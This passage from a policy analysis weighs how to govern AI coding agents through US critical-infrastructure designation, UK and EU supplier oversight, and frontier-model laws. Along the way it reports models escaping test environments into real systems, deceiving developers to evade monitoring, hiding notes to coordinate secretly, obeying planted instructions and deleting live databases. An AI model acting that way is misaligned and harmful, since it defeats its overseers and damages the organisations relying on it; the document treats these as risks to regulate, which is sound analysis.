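Kelly and Maksimov say that no comparable authority governs the AI sector's risks at the scale its integration demands. That claim is harder to defend for coding agents, because the federal definition of critical software already fits most of them, and a bank that uses one still answers to its banking regulator. But each of these arrangements covers only one buyer or one industry, so even if they all worked as intended, they could miss an attack that spreads through a single provider into five industries.

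Wide-access agents are a poor fit for a critical-infrastructure sector of their own because they are one kind of product inside an industry that is already on the list of critical sectors. The test results fit better with putting a few providers on a priority list, or with protecting the function of producing and updating essential software.

### An agent that keeps working while it does harm

In the advocates' worst scenario, AI systems appear to perform well after an attack while malicious code spreads through whatever they support. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns of such attacks and also quotes the statutory phrase "incapacity or destruction". Read literally, that phrase doesn't cover an agent that never stops working, and the group doesn't explain how it would.

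An advocate could argue that discovering the attack would lead to incapacity in the ordinary sense. A provider that learned attackers had controlled its agent for three months would presumably shut the agent down, and its customers would have to stop releasing software until they had checked everything the agent wrote. This could affect thousands of organisations at once. However, this reading leaves out any theft or sabotage before the discovery.

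The existing sectors offer some support for a looser reading. They include dams and chemical plants, where people fear a flood or toxic cloud at least as much as the loss of electricity or chemicals. So the government already protects some assets partly because of the harm they could do. The comparison with agents is imperfect, though, because a hijacked agent may still be doing all its usual work, while a dam that floods a valley has plainly failed.

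Officials could probably stretch the definition, since the president decides which sectors count and designation mostly brings them help. But that would be a much weaker basis for binding duties, which companies have reason to challenge in court. Congress could remove the doubt by adding "corruption" to the statute, a word already in CISA's description of national critical functions.

### Why space and the bioeconomy missed out

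CISA has already proposed evaluating two other candidates for critical-infrastructure status, space systems and the bioeconomy (the industries built on biology and biotechnology). In 2023 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission 2.0, a think tank that grew out of a congressional commission, recommended designating space systems. It argued that adversaries had already attacked them, that other critical sectors depended on them and that they had unusual technical features. Advocates of designating AI now make much the same arguments.

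President Biden's 2024 memorandum renewed the list of 16 critical-infrastructure sectors without adding either candidate, space or the bioeconomy. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, senior officials explained that space was already too much a part of other sectors for a separate one to make sense, and that the risks to the bioeconomy were not unique enough.

Kelly and Maksimov say AI differs from both space and the bioeconomy. The Defense Department already regulated military uses of space, and the Federal Communications Commission regulated satellite communications, but AI has no equivalent regulators. The bioeconomy's hazards resembled those of other sectors, while AI faces poisoned training data, stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and distillation, in which a rival copies a model by training another one on its answers. They add that much depends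 on a few models.

The distinction between AI and the bioeconomy mostly holds. Data poisoning and distillation are problems for AI but not for chemical plants or water utilities. Dependence on a few suppliers is less distinctive, since cloud computing also depends on a few suppliers, and its advocates have also sought critical-infrastructure status.

The distinction from space is much weaker because it doesn't address the officials' reason for refusing. They refused to designate space because it was spread across many sectors, and AI is spread across even more. Kelly and Maksimov begin by describing AI as embedded in government, defence, existing infrastructure and private business. They could argue that this spread is a reason for designation, because people in each sector see only their own part of a shared risk. That is a reasonable argument, but it implies that the officials were wrong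 about space. The precedent is even harder to distinguish for coding agents alone, because they are software used in every sector and software already has its own sector.

### What former and current officials expect

Two former officials told Johnson that they expect some form of designation. Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, thinks the government will one day cover at least the most advanced models, either in a new sector or in an existing one such as information technology. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center and co-wrote the Carnegie study *Load-Bearing*, expects the government to designate companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, along with data-centre operators. Their predictions don't show that designation would help.

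They also see practical obstacles. Hayden predicts that agencies would fight over which one should lead, as they did when officials tried to assign responsibility for space. The Commerce and Treasury departments have taken prominent roles in AI policy under President Trump. Kolasky doubts that the government could add a sector and tell it to function like the other 16, because the ways those function are "all over the place."

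The Trump administration has shown little interest in a separate sector. GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* reported that Nick Andersen, the agency's acting director, described AI as derived from critical infrastructure and the data centres and communications networks behind it as "probably critical". This is not a very good argument, since hospitals depend on electricity and are critical anyway. Pendleton and colleagues also point out that AI needs power and water, but power and transport systems increasingly need AI too.

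Andersen's broader approach may suit the narrow version better than a new sector would. He wants CISA to shift its focus from whole industries to the specific systems whose compromise would do the most damage. Those systems might include the channel a major provider uses to update its coding agent, although Andersen's examples were more traditional, such as power grid connections and health care databases.

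By the autumn, the administration was treating AI mainly as a means of protecting or attacking infrastructure. Starks reported in September that officials wanted to build AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity. In November, the White House task force discussed getting critical sectors to report attacks carried out with AI, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026). Such reports could reveal a good deal about attackers, but a bank would not necessarily report a flaw inserted by its own coding agent.

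### What designation would bring

Industries designated as critical infrastructure get government help, much of it free. Johnson lists incident response, help maintaining operations, cybersecurity software, access to a federal monitoring system and threat intelligence tailored to the recipient. A large AI provider already employs capable security staff, so it would probably benefit most from the threat intelligence. Private companies struggle to defend themselves on their own against foreign governments, and federal agencies may know about an attack before the target does.

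Designation would also give the sector a place in the government's system of councils, where companies and officials discuss threats in private. Homeland Security ended the previous system in 2025 and replaced it on 1 July 2026 with the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure, or ANCHOR-CI. In CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, a former CISA official describes councils for individual sectors, threats that affect several sectors, issues that do not fit neatly into any sector, and regions. The CISA director can approve or remove members of the sector councils.

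The former official argues that the old councils dealt badly with threats that cross sectors because they handled each sector separately. A flaw in one cloud service or industrial software platform could harm hospitals, pipelines and banks at once, and so could a compromised coding agent. CISA could therefore bring the main providers and some of their largest customers into a cross-sector council without waiting for the president to create a sector. Hayden told Johnson that ANCHOR-CI also lets the CISA director add individual companies to existing sectors. This weakens the case for a new AI sector, because some of the coordination that advocates want no longer requires one.

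Kolasky considers it an open question whether ANCHOR-CI will work better than its predecessor. Its councils can meet without public notice and without the balanced membership required of other federal advisory committees, although their records remain open to freedom-of-information requests. Companies may speak more frankly in private, but the spillovers from a compromised agent would fall on people who never bought one, and they may have no representative at the meetings.

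Designation carries few binding duties. The main one that advocates cite is reporting cyber incidents, and that requirement was not yet in force in late 2026. Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), covered companies will have to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24, but only once CISA issues a final rule. It proposed a rule in April 2024, missed the statutory deadline for the final one and then aimed for September 2026, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). It also scheduled town hall meetings for input on how it might refine the rule's scope and burden, according to a Federal Register notice.

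CISA sent the final CIRCIA rule to the White House on 1 October with its deadlines fixed but its scope still open, according to Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026). Days earlier, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had said officials were putting a lot of attention into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The White House was still reviewing the rule on 10 November, when Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reported that CISA had added questions about attackers' techniques to its existing incident reporting form.

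Americans for Responsible Innovation says that designation would bring the AI sector under CIRCIA. Designation may change less than this suggests, because a large provider of coding agents arguably belongs to the information technology sector already, and the final rule will settle which companies in each sector have to report. Still, mandatory reports would let CISA notice if a bank, a hospital and a pipeline company all had trouble with the same agent in one week, which no purchase contract can do.

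Reporting has limits too. A company cannot report an attack it has not noticed, which is the main difficulty with a hijacked agent that seems to work normally. If an agent misreads an instruction and deletes a live database, with no attacker involved, the deletion may not count as a cyber incident. And even with a full set of reports, CISA could not order a provider to fix anything. Financial authorities in Britain and the EU, by contrast, can supervise some technology suppliers directly.

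### Whether CISA could do the job

The federal services that make designation attractive come largely from CISA, which has shrunk. The agency lost roughly a third of its workforce after the beginning of 2025, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), and the president's budget proposal for the following year would have cut as many as 766 more full-time posts. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that CISA was operating at less than half its capacity (FDD, 2026). CISA has also scaled back its help to infrastructure operators, as McKay reported in November in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (2026).

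CISA's political position is also weak. Geller found that the agency was missing from public discussion of the White House AI task force, though it may have been involved behind the scenes. At a confirmation hearing on 19 November, Michael LoSapio, a Palantir executive whom President Trump nominated to run CISA, avoided questions about its budget, staffing and priorities (Geller, 2026, *Trump's CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities*).

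Critics can reasonably ask what support a new sector would receive. CISA is already the lead agency for eight of the 16 sectors. After Chinese hackers broke into American telecommunications companies, the chairman of the House homeland security committee raised concerns about how CISA had handled its role in that sector, according to CyberScoop's *CISA official advises agencies not to get too hung up*. Giving CISA a ninth sector, with some of the world's largest companies in it, could draw staff away from water utilities, which have far less money to protect themselves.

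Advocates can fairly reply that a shortage of staff is a reason to hire people or choose another lead agency, and has no bearing on whether coding agents are critical. The report by Americans for Responsible Innovation does not name a lead agency. Maksimov told Johnson that CISA made the most sense because of its experience across sectors, while acknowledging other options. The group also wants Congress to build up the government's capacity, and a formal designation might help justify the money.

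Axios reported in May that CISA also planned to hire more than 300 people for critical roles, and by September it was close to filling hundreds of vacancies, according to *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026). But new staff take time to become useful, and CISA was finishing the CIRCIA rule and setting up ANCHOR-CI at the same time.

The reply works better for the narrow version than for the broad one. A lead agency for the whole AI sector would have to deal with chip factories, data centres, model developers and delivery platforms, and CISA will not be able to take that on soon. A small team could keep in touch with a handful of coding-agent providers, learn how each protects its update channel, and check incident reports for a shared cause. But the team would depend on the providers' cooperation, because designation alone would not give it the power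 to demand documents, run tests or order changes.

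## The case for supervising a few suppliers directly

Financial regulators in Britain and the European Union can demand information from some technology suppliers, inspect them and, as a last resort, stop them from serving financial firms. They gained these powers because so many banks relied on the same few cloud companies. Supporters of direct supervision want to treat the main providers of coding agents the same way. The rules would apply to a few named companies instead of a whole sector, and they would be binding, unlike most of the duties attached to critical-infrastructure designation in the US.

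### Why one bank cannot manage the risk alone

Suppose forty banks use the same coding agent to maintain their payment software. Each bank can buy and confine the agent carefully, but it cannot easily see how many of the others use it or would switch to the same replacement in an emergency. Even a bank that knew this and left the provider would still suffer if the banks it exchanges payments with failed together. A regulator responsible for all forty can see the overlap and has good reason to act on it.

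The Bank of England came to this view through cloud computing. Its Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, began monitoring shared suppliers in 2017. By 2021 it had concluded that relying on a small number of them could endanger financial stability unless regulators oversaw their resilience more directly, according to HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024). Parliament gave regulators the powers to do so in 2023. Later events have supported the committee's concern. A cloud outage in October 2025 affected many financial firms, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. Walker's *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (2026) reports that outside suppliers caused a third of the technology failures in the EU's first annual report on such incidents.

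Financial firms also know much less about the AI they buy than about the AI they build. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports on a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which only 24% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of third-party AI systems, compared with 77% for their own. 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. Third-party AI made up 53% of the systems that firms rated most important, up from 35% in 2024. These figures cover AI from all vendors, so they don't show how many firms use the same one.

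The regulator oversees only those of a supplier's services that the financial system depends on. Overseeing Amazon's cloud, for example, gives it no authority over Amazon's retail business.

### How a supplier gets onto the British list

HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, decides which suppliers come under this kind of oversight as "critical third parties". It may designate a supplier only if it thinks that a failure or disruption of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. By law, it must consider how much essential activities depend on those services, and how many and what types of financial firms use them. The supplier's size is not one of the listed factors, so a small company that forty banks depend on might qualify before a much larger one that they could easily stop using.

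The process usually starts when the Bank of England, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (the part of the Bank that oversees the soundness of banks and insurers) recommend a supplier to the Treasury. The Treasury then writes to the supplier, which normally has three months to respond. The Treasury aims to decide within another three months. If it designates the company, it does so through regulations that Parliament neither debates nor approves, and it tells the company by letter which of its services count as material. The regulators review those services periodically and can recommend that the Treasury end a company's designation.

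The rules took effect in January 2025 but applied to no companies for eighteen months, because the Treasury had not designated any. On 10 July 2026 it named the first four in *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*: the British or European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. Oversight began three days later.

In a second round on 17 November, the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). BlackRock is best known as an asset manager, but it also supplies investment software to other financial institutions. The government expects the list to stay short, although the law sets no limit.

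### What a designated supplier has to do

British regulators call their role in supervising designated suppliers, such as cloud companies, "oversight". They stress that it differs from authorisation, the permission a bank needs before it can do business. Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* lists six fundamental rules for these suppliers. They must act with integrity, take due skill and care, be prudent, manage risk effectively, run their affairs responsibly, and be open with regulators.

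The first five rules mainly cover systemic services, meaning those whose failure could spread through the financial system, but the duty of openness covers everything the supplier sells. So if a coding agent began inserting flaws into a hospital's software, its provider might have to tell the financial regulators, even though those regulators could not control how it serves hospitals.

More detailed rules cover governance, supply chains, cyber security, incidents and changes to the service. The rules on changes could matter a lot for coding agents, since providers can change the agents mid-contract. A regulator could ask how a provider tests a new model before releasing it to every bank at once, while a single bank that asked might not get an answer.

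Regulators can also require suppliers to assess themselves, test how they would cope with a serious incident, and submit to reviews by outside experts, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. Tests of a coding agent should cover more than how quickly the service recovers from a shutdown, because an attacker controlling the agent is more dangerous than an outage. A useful test might begin with the discovery that attackers had controlled the agent for a month. The provider would then have to work out which changes the agent had made, at which banks, and how to reverse them.

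The supplier must report any real incident in phases to the regulators and the affected firms. It must also plan how to help customers leave and recover their data. A purchase contract could include some of these duties, but a small bank would struggle to negotiate them. Regulators can also check whether the supplier is complying.

If a supplier breaks the rules, the regulators can criticise it publicly, attach conditions to its services, or stop it from serving financial firms. The threat of a ban may not be very credible against a major cloud company, because banning one could cause the kind of disruption the regime exists to prevent. It is more credible against a coding agent, because a bank that loses its agent can usually keep its payment system running.

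### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It sets rules for how financial firms manage technology risk and lets authorities oversee critical technology suppliers. The three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets, jointly decide which suppliers are critical.

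Financial firms in the EU keep registers of their contracts for technology services, and the authorities used these to see which suppliers the firms had in common, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains. Britain does not yet collect such data routinely, but its financial firms will have to submit registers of their material suppliers from March 2027, which should help regulators find further candidates for direct supervision.

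The European authorities then assess how critical each supplier is. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* lists four criteria: the likely impact of a large-scale operational failure at the supplier, the importance of the financial firms that rely on it, how concentrated that reliance is within each part of the financial sector, and how easily firms could replace its services. A supplier the authorities consider critical can object in writing before the decision is final.

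In November 2025 the authorities published a list of 19 suppliers. It included arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, as well as IBM, Bloomberg, the London Stock Exchange Group, the telecommunications company Orange and Tata Consultancy Services, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*. Morgan Lewis thought some suppliers missing from the list arguably met the criteria, and pointed to a global technology outage on the day it was published. The authorities are supposed to update the list every year, but Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* still listed the original 19 on 3 December 2026.

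Each supplier's lead overseer can request information, investigate and inspect the supplier, and recommend changes. A supplier that rejects a recommendation must explain why. The authorities can then publicise the refusal and, as a last resort, make financial firms suspend or end their use of the service. The law also allows financial penalties in some circumstances.

Suppliers pay for this oversight through annual fees. Britain is still deciding how to charge them, and its regulators have asked for income data from companies that are already designated or expect to be, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

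It is less clear how much control European regulators have over American companies. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that risk managers questioned this soon after the EU published its list. The list includes some suppliers' EU subsidiaries, but regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited. The same problem would arise with coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI or GitHub. A European subsidiary can respond to regulators, but the people who decide when to release a new model probably work for the American parent.

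### Have regulators designated an AI company?

In early December 2026, neither list included a specialist AI developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Google and Microsoft sell AI models and agents, but the British Treasury described them as cloud service providers when it designated them.

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. The committee welcomed the four cloud designations in July, but added that the government might need to consider specific AI firms as financial companies used more AI, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026). The November round added no AI firms. Designation normally takes about six months, so an AI company that the regulators first recommended in December would be unlikely to join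 the list before the middle of 2027.

EU officials went further in public at a conference in Paris on 2 December. According to Business Quarter, they indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet DORA's criteria in future. The officials gave no timetable. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining the framework.

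A provider that wants to sell to cautious banks might welcome designation because it could then tell them that a regulator inspects it. Banks should be careful about taking much comfort from this, because designation means only that a supplier's failure would be dangerous.

### Buying an agent through a designated cloud

Some banks may already use coding agents bought through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. British oversight of those agents probably depends on which legal entity supplies them and whether regulators count the service as systemic. The Treasury designates companies, but most of the rules apply only to their systemic services, which its July announcement did not list.

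The British designation names Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited. If another company in the group supplies GitHub Copilot to a bank, for example, the rules may not apply to that company directly. If Microsoft Ireland supplies it, the main rules apply only if the regulators consider Copilot, or a larger service that includes it, systemic. When a bank buys an agent directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, the supplier has no such oversight.

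The outcome is less clear when a designated cloud company hosts a model that somebody else developed. If a bank uses such a model through Amazon's cloud, and regulators count the hosting service as systemic, Amazon would have to manage the risks in its own supply chain, which presumably includes the model's developer. Morgan Lewis suggests that EU authorities might likewise reach a supplier's suppliers by examining how designated companies manage subcontractors. But this would supervise the developer only indirectly. Amazon can keep the servers running and insist on notice of changes, but it may know no more than the bank about why the model wrote a flawed line of code.

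### Would a coding agent used by forty banks qualify?

If the forty banks' shared agent went offline for a day, payments would continue, because the banks' software runs without it. Some security fixes might be late, but the outage would hardly threaten the British financial system. The case for treating an agent as critical would be stronger if it also ran live systems, for example by restarting failed servers overnight.

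Suppose the agent stays online and introduces the same subtle error into all forty banks' payment software. If the banks release the changes, payments could start to fail at all of them at once. The British test fits this case better than the American definition of critical infrastructure, which requires "incapacity or destruction", because a service that delivers sabotaged code has arguably failed even if it never stopped. The British test also covers threats to confidence. If customers learned that one compromised agent had been changing the software at forty banks, they might rush to move their money even if no one had lost any.

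DORA's criteria give a more mixed result. The agent's customers are important and their reliance on it is concentrated, which favors designation. But "large-scale operational failure" describes an outage more naturally than a sabotaged update, and the case for designation would be weaker if a bank could easily switch to a rival. Ease of switching is a sensible criterion for cloud hosting, where a quick replacement limits the harm. It works less well for a coding agent, because switching does not remove the flaws that the old agent left behind.

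The registers could also fail to show the problem. A bank might record its coding agent as a convenience for developers, even if the agent can release changes to the payment system. The forty banks might also buy from ten different software companies that all use the same model. Business Quarter notes that financial firms must consider their dependence on a model developer even when their contract is with another supplier. To find the overlap, regulators would need to know who sells each product, which model it uses and what the agent can change.

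A provider could reasonably be considered critical if its agent can change live payment software at many large banks. The case is much weaker if the banks' own engineers review and release the code it writes. Regulators would therefore have to check the banks' settings before deciding whether the provider is critical.

### What financial oversight leaves out

These regimes protect the financial system. They don't cover a water company or an online shop that uses the same agent as the banks, and the regulators would have no reason to act on a fault that affected only hospitals. Other customers might still benefit if the provider improved the product for everyone, but the provider could instead build a better-protected version for banks and leave the ordinary one unchanged.

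Governments could give similar powers to regulators in energy, health and other industries. A large provider might then face several overseers, each asking for its own tests and reports about the same agent. Cooperation could reduce this duplication. British and EU authorities signed an agreement in January 2026 to coordinate their oversight of critical suppliers. But those authorities share a concern with finance, whereas an energy regulator and a banking regulator might want quite different things from a coding agent.

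The regimes also focus on keeping services running. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) limits oversight to the resilience of the services that suppliers provide to UK financial firms. The cyber-security rules should help protect the channel through which a supplier sends updates, and they might let a regulator ask how well an agent resists malicious instructions hidden in the files it reads. But the regime grew out of concern about cloud computing, and a supplier with excellent backup systems could still sell an agent that makes bad changes to code.

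Banks remain responsible for the risks their suppliers create. This seems right for coding agents, because the bank decides whether the agent can access live systems, and a regulator examining the provider would not see those settings. The danger is that both sides become less careful. Morgan Lewis expects that some designated suppliers may argue that official oversight should reassure customers, and may try to fit the controls they grant customers into their new compliance procedures. A bank that accepted less access to information for that reason could end up knowing less about its agent than before.

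Regulators have very little experience supervising suppliers directly. By early December 2026, British regulators had overseen their first four suppliers for less than five months, and Morrison Foerster thought it unclear what the regulators' promise of a "proportionate" approach would mean in practice. Suppliers and their customers had disagreed about the rules before they took effect, with suppliers wanting lower compliance costs and financial firms wanting more accountability and information. Neither regime has yet had to decide what makes a coding agent resilient, which may depend largely on how the developer trained and tested the model before any bank bought it.

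## The case for regulating model developers instead

A developer settles much of a coding agent's behaviour when it trains the underlying model, so some people want the law to apply at that stage, before a bank buys the agent or a regulator inspects the supplier. They argue that the danger lies in what the model can do, since a model that can break into a well-defended network could do it from any product built on it. The developer should therefore have to deal with the problem once, before release, so that officials don't have to police every tool and deployment. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican working on one of the federal proposals, as saying that developers "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use.

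This view gained ground quickly in 2026. According to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), White House officials had dismissed concerns about AI and national security for months, but their position shifted after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, in April.

### What a developer can fix that a customer cannot

A developer can test a model before anyone depends on it, compare it with earlier versions and retrain it if something is wrong, while a customer can only run trials on the finished product.

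Probably the best argument for regulating developers is that it deals with a shared fault at its source. Suppose the forty banks in the earlier example use ten suppliers that all build on one model. If that model tends to obey instructions hidden in web pages, each supplier can add its own filter, but some of the filters will be poor. The developer can reduce the weakness for everyone at once, and nobody has to work out first which banks use which model.

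### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) gives the law's definition of a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that train such models and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

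A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must summarise its risk assessments and disclose how far outsiders took part in them. It must also regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models inside the company. This internal use is the only kind of deployment the law covers in much detail, and in this case the developer is also the deployer.

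Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. They have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers.

These rules would cover fewer coding-agent failures than one might expect. Suppose an agent built on a frontier model puts a flaw into the billing software of 300 companies and costs them $200 million. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. Most types of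 incident are reportable only if they involve harm from a catastrophic risk, or a death or injury, so the developer would probably not have to report the billing failure. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, which the developer must report even if nobody has been hurt.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that New York, like California, generally requires developers to report an incident only if it caused actual harm.

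Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). California only requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. An auditor can check whether a developer kept its promises, which is valuable, but presumably would not inspect the permissions of a hospital's coding agent.

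### The voluntary federal framework

The federal government has relied mainly on agreements with companies. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that this is a licensing system in practice, since the Commerce Department used export controls that same month to force Anthropic to withdraw two models.

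The administration has since said that it agreed on a testing framework with OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, but it had not made the framework public by mid-October, as Johnson reported in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026). In November it was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. Federal testing has mostly measured what models can do, without restricting them. A hospital choosing a coding agent can't learn from the framework whether anyone tested the model with access to live systems, or how it performed.

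### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None would override stronger state laws. They differ over who tests a model and what happens next:

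| Proposal | Status on 4 December 2026 | Main controls | What brings the duties into play |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Revised by Rep. Lori Trahan after its introduction in July | Independent organisations verify models. No binding federal safety standards. | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations, in the July version |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced by Sen. Adam Schiff on 3 December | Independent organisations verify models, and the developer needs approval before release | Releasing an advanced model |
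| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft from Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators work inside the companies and test models against government standards | Deploying a frontier model, inside the company or outside it |

None of the duties that Hashim and colleagues describe depends on the access a customer gives an agent. The July version of the FRONTIER Act defines both the model and its developer by training compute, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The developer therefore has the same duties for an agent that can edit a single folder as for one with access to a hospital's live systems, if both run on the same model.

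The SAFE AI Act comes closest to an access rule in its liability provision, which would hold developers responsible for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. An agent with wide access can do more damage to outsiders, so a liable developer would have good reason to ship strict default settings or charge more for unattended use. Courts would still have to decide what "unintended" means when an attacker has hijacked the agent or the customer has switched off the sandbox. The draft would also let the regulator require meaningful human oversight, but Hashim and colleagues understand this as a way to restrict automated AI research, which is very different from controlling an agent's access to a shop's password system.

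An earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have improved on the state laws in one respect that matters for coding agents. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the draft's definition of a critical safety incident did not require actual harm. A near miss, such as an engineer catching a sabotaged update an hour before release, would have been more likely to count. But the draft left out the states' provision on models that deceive their developers.

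None of this is law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no progress on the July bill since the House sent it to the Energy and Commerce and Science committees. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led that version with Trahan, is not formally a sponsor of the revised one. The current Congress ends in early January, so sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce their bills. If the SAFE AI Act passed, most of its measures would not start for 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency power to halt a model.

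### The October guidance on test environments

In October 2026, CISA, the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre published guidance for developers on securing the environments where they test models. Several companies had disclosed that models escaped from such environments over the summer and broke into real organisations' systems. The guidance is voluntary, but Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) calls it the federal government's most detailed advice on the subject.

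The agencies want technical barriers around each test and monitoring from outside the test to ensure the model does not use tools or privileges it should not have. Testers should search for hidden notes and unauthorised messages that agents could use to work together in secret. Developers should not rely only on other AI systems to supervise the model. They should write policies for when to shut down a model or a test, and senior executives should take part in decisions to pause or restart a project.

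The guidance also recommends that security teams assess the harness, the host computer and the surrounding network as well as the model, since each layer can stop unauthorised access or reveal odd behaviour. This fits awkwardly with the idea that the danger lies in the model. If developers should assess these layers in their laboratories, banks surely should too.

The agencies also encourage developers to work with independent, external auditors, but independence is a problem. Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that OpenAI tightly controls which outsiders can examine its unreleased models. Testers can publish some findings, including those about potentially catastrophic risks, but nondisclosure agreements stop them from discussing other parts of their work. An auditor that depends on the developer for access, and may lose it, is in a weak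 position to report bad findings. The White House's SI Force (the government now prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence") has since gone further, giving frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds have asked for formal standards, including protections against agents that exceed their intended permissions. In their letter, these protections apply to the environments where companies develop, train, test and internally use advanced systems, so they would guard the public against accidents at OpenAI but would not affect the online shop's settings.

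### What rules on developers would miss

An agent can delete a live database with one command if its credentials allow it, and a model well below California's training-compute threshold is capable of this. A good harness can also make a modest model much more capable, as the old result with GPT-3.5 suggests, and training compute does not measure the harness. California's legislators acknowledged in their findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future and need further legislation. They were thinking about models that become more dangerous, but a hospital can create a serious risk today by giving an unremarkable model administrator rights.

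A software company that licenses a frontier model and builds a coding agent around it writes the harness, chooses the tools and runs the update channel. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and has used or intends to use the required computing power. The software company does not meet this definition, even if it fine-tunes the model a little, so it probably has no duties under the act. If attackers take over the company's update channel, they can reach every customer without touching the model. The model's developer may have nothing to report either, because the law excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

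Careless settings are the hardest problem for developers to fix. A test before release measures how often the model disobeys instructions in conditions the tester chose, so it can't show which customers will later remove the safeguards.

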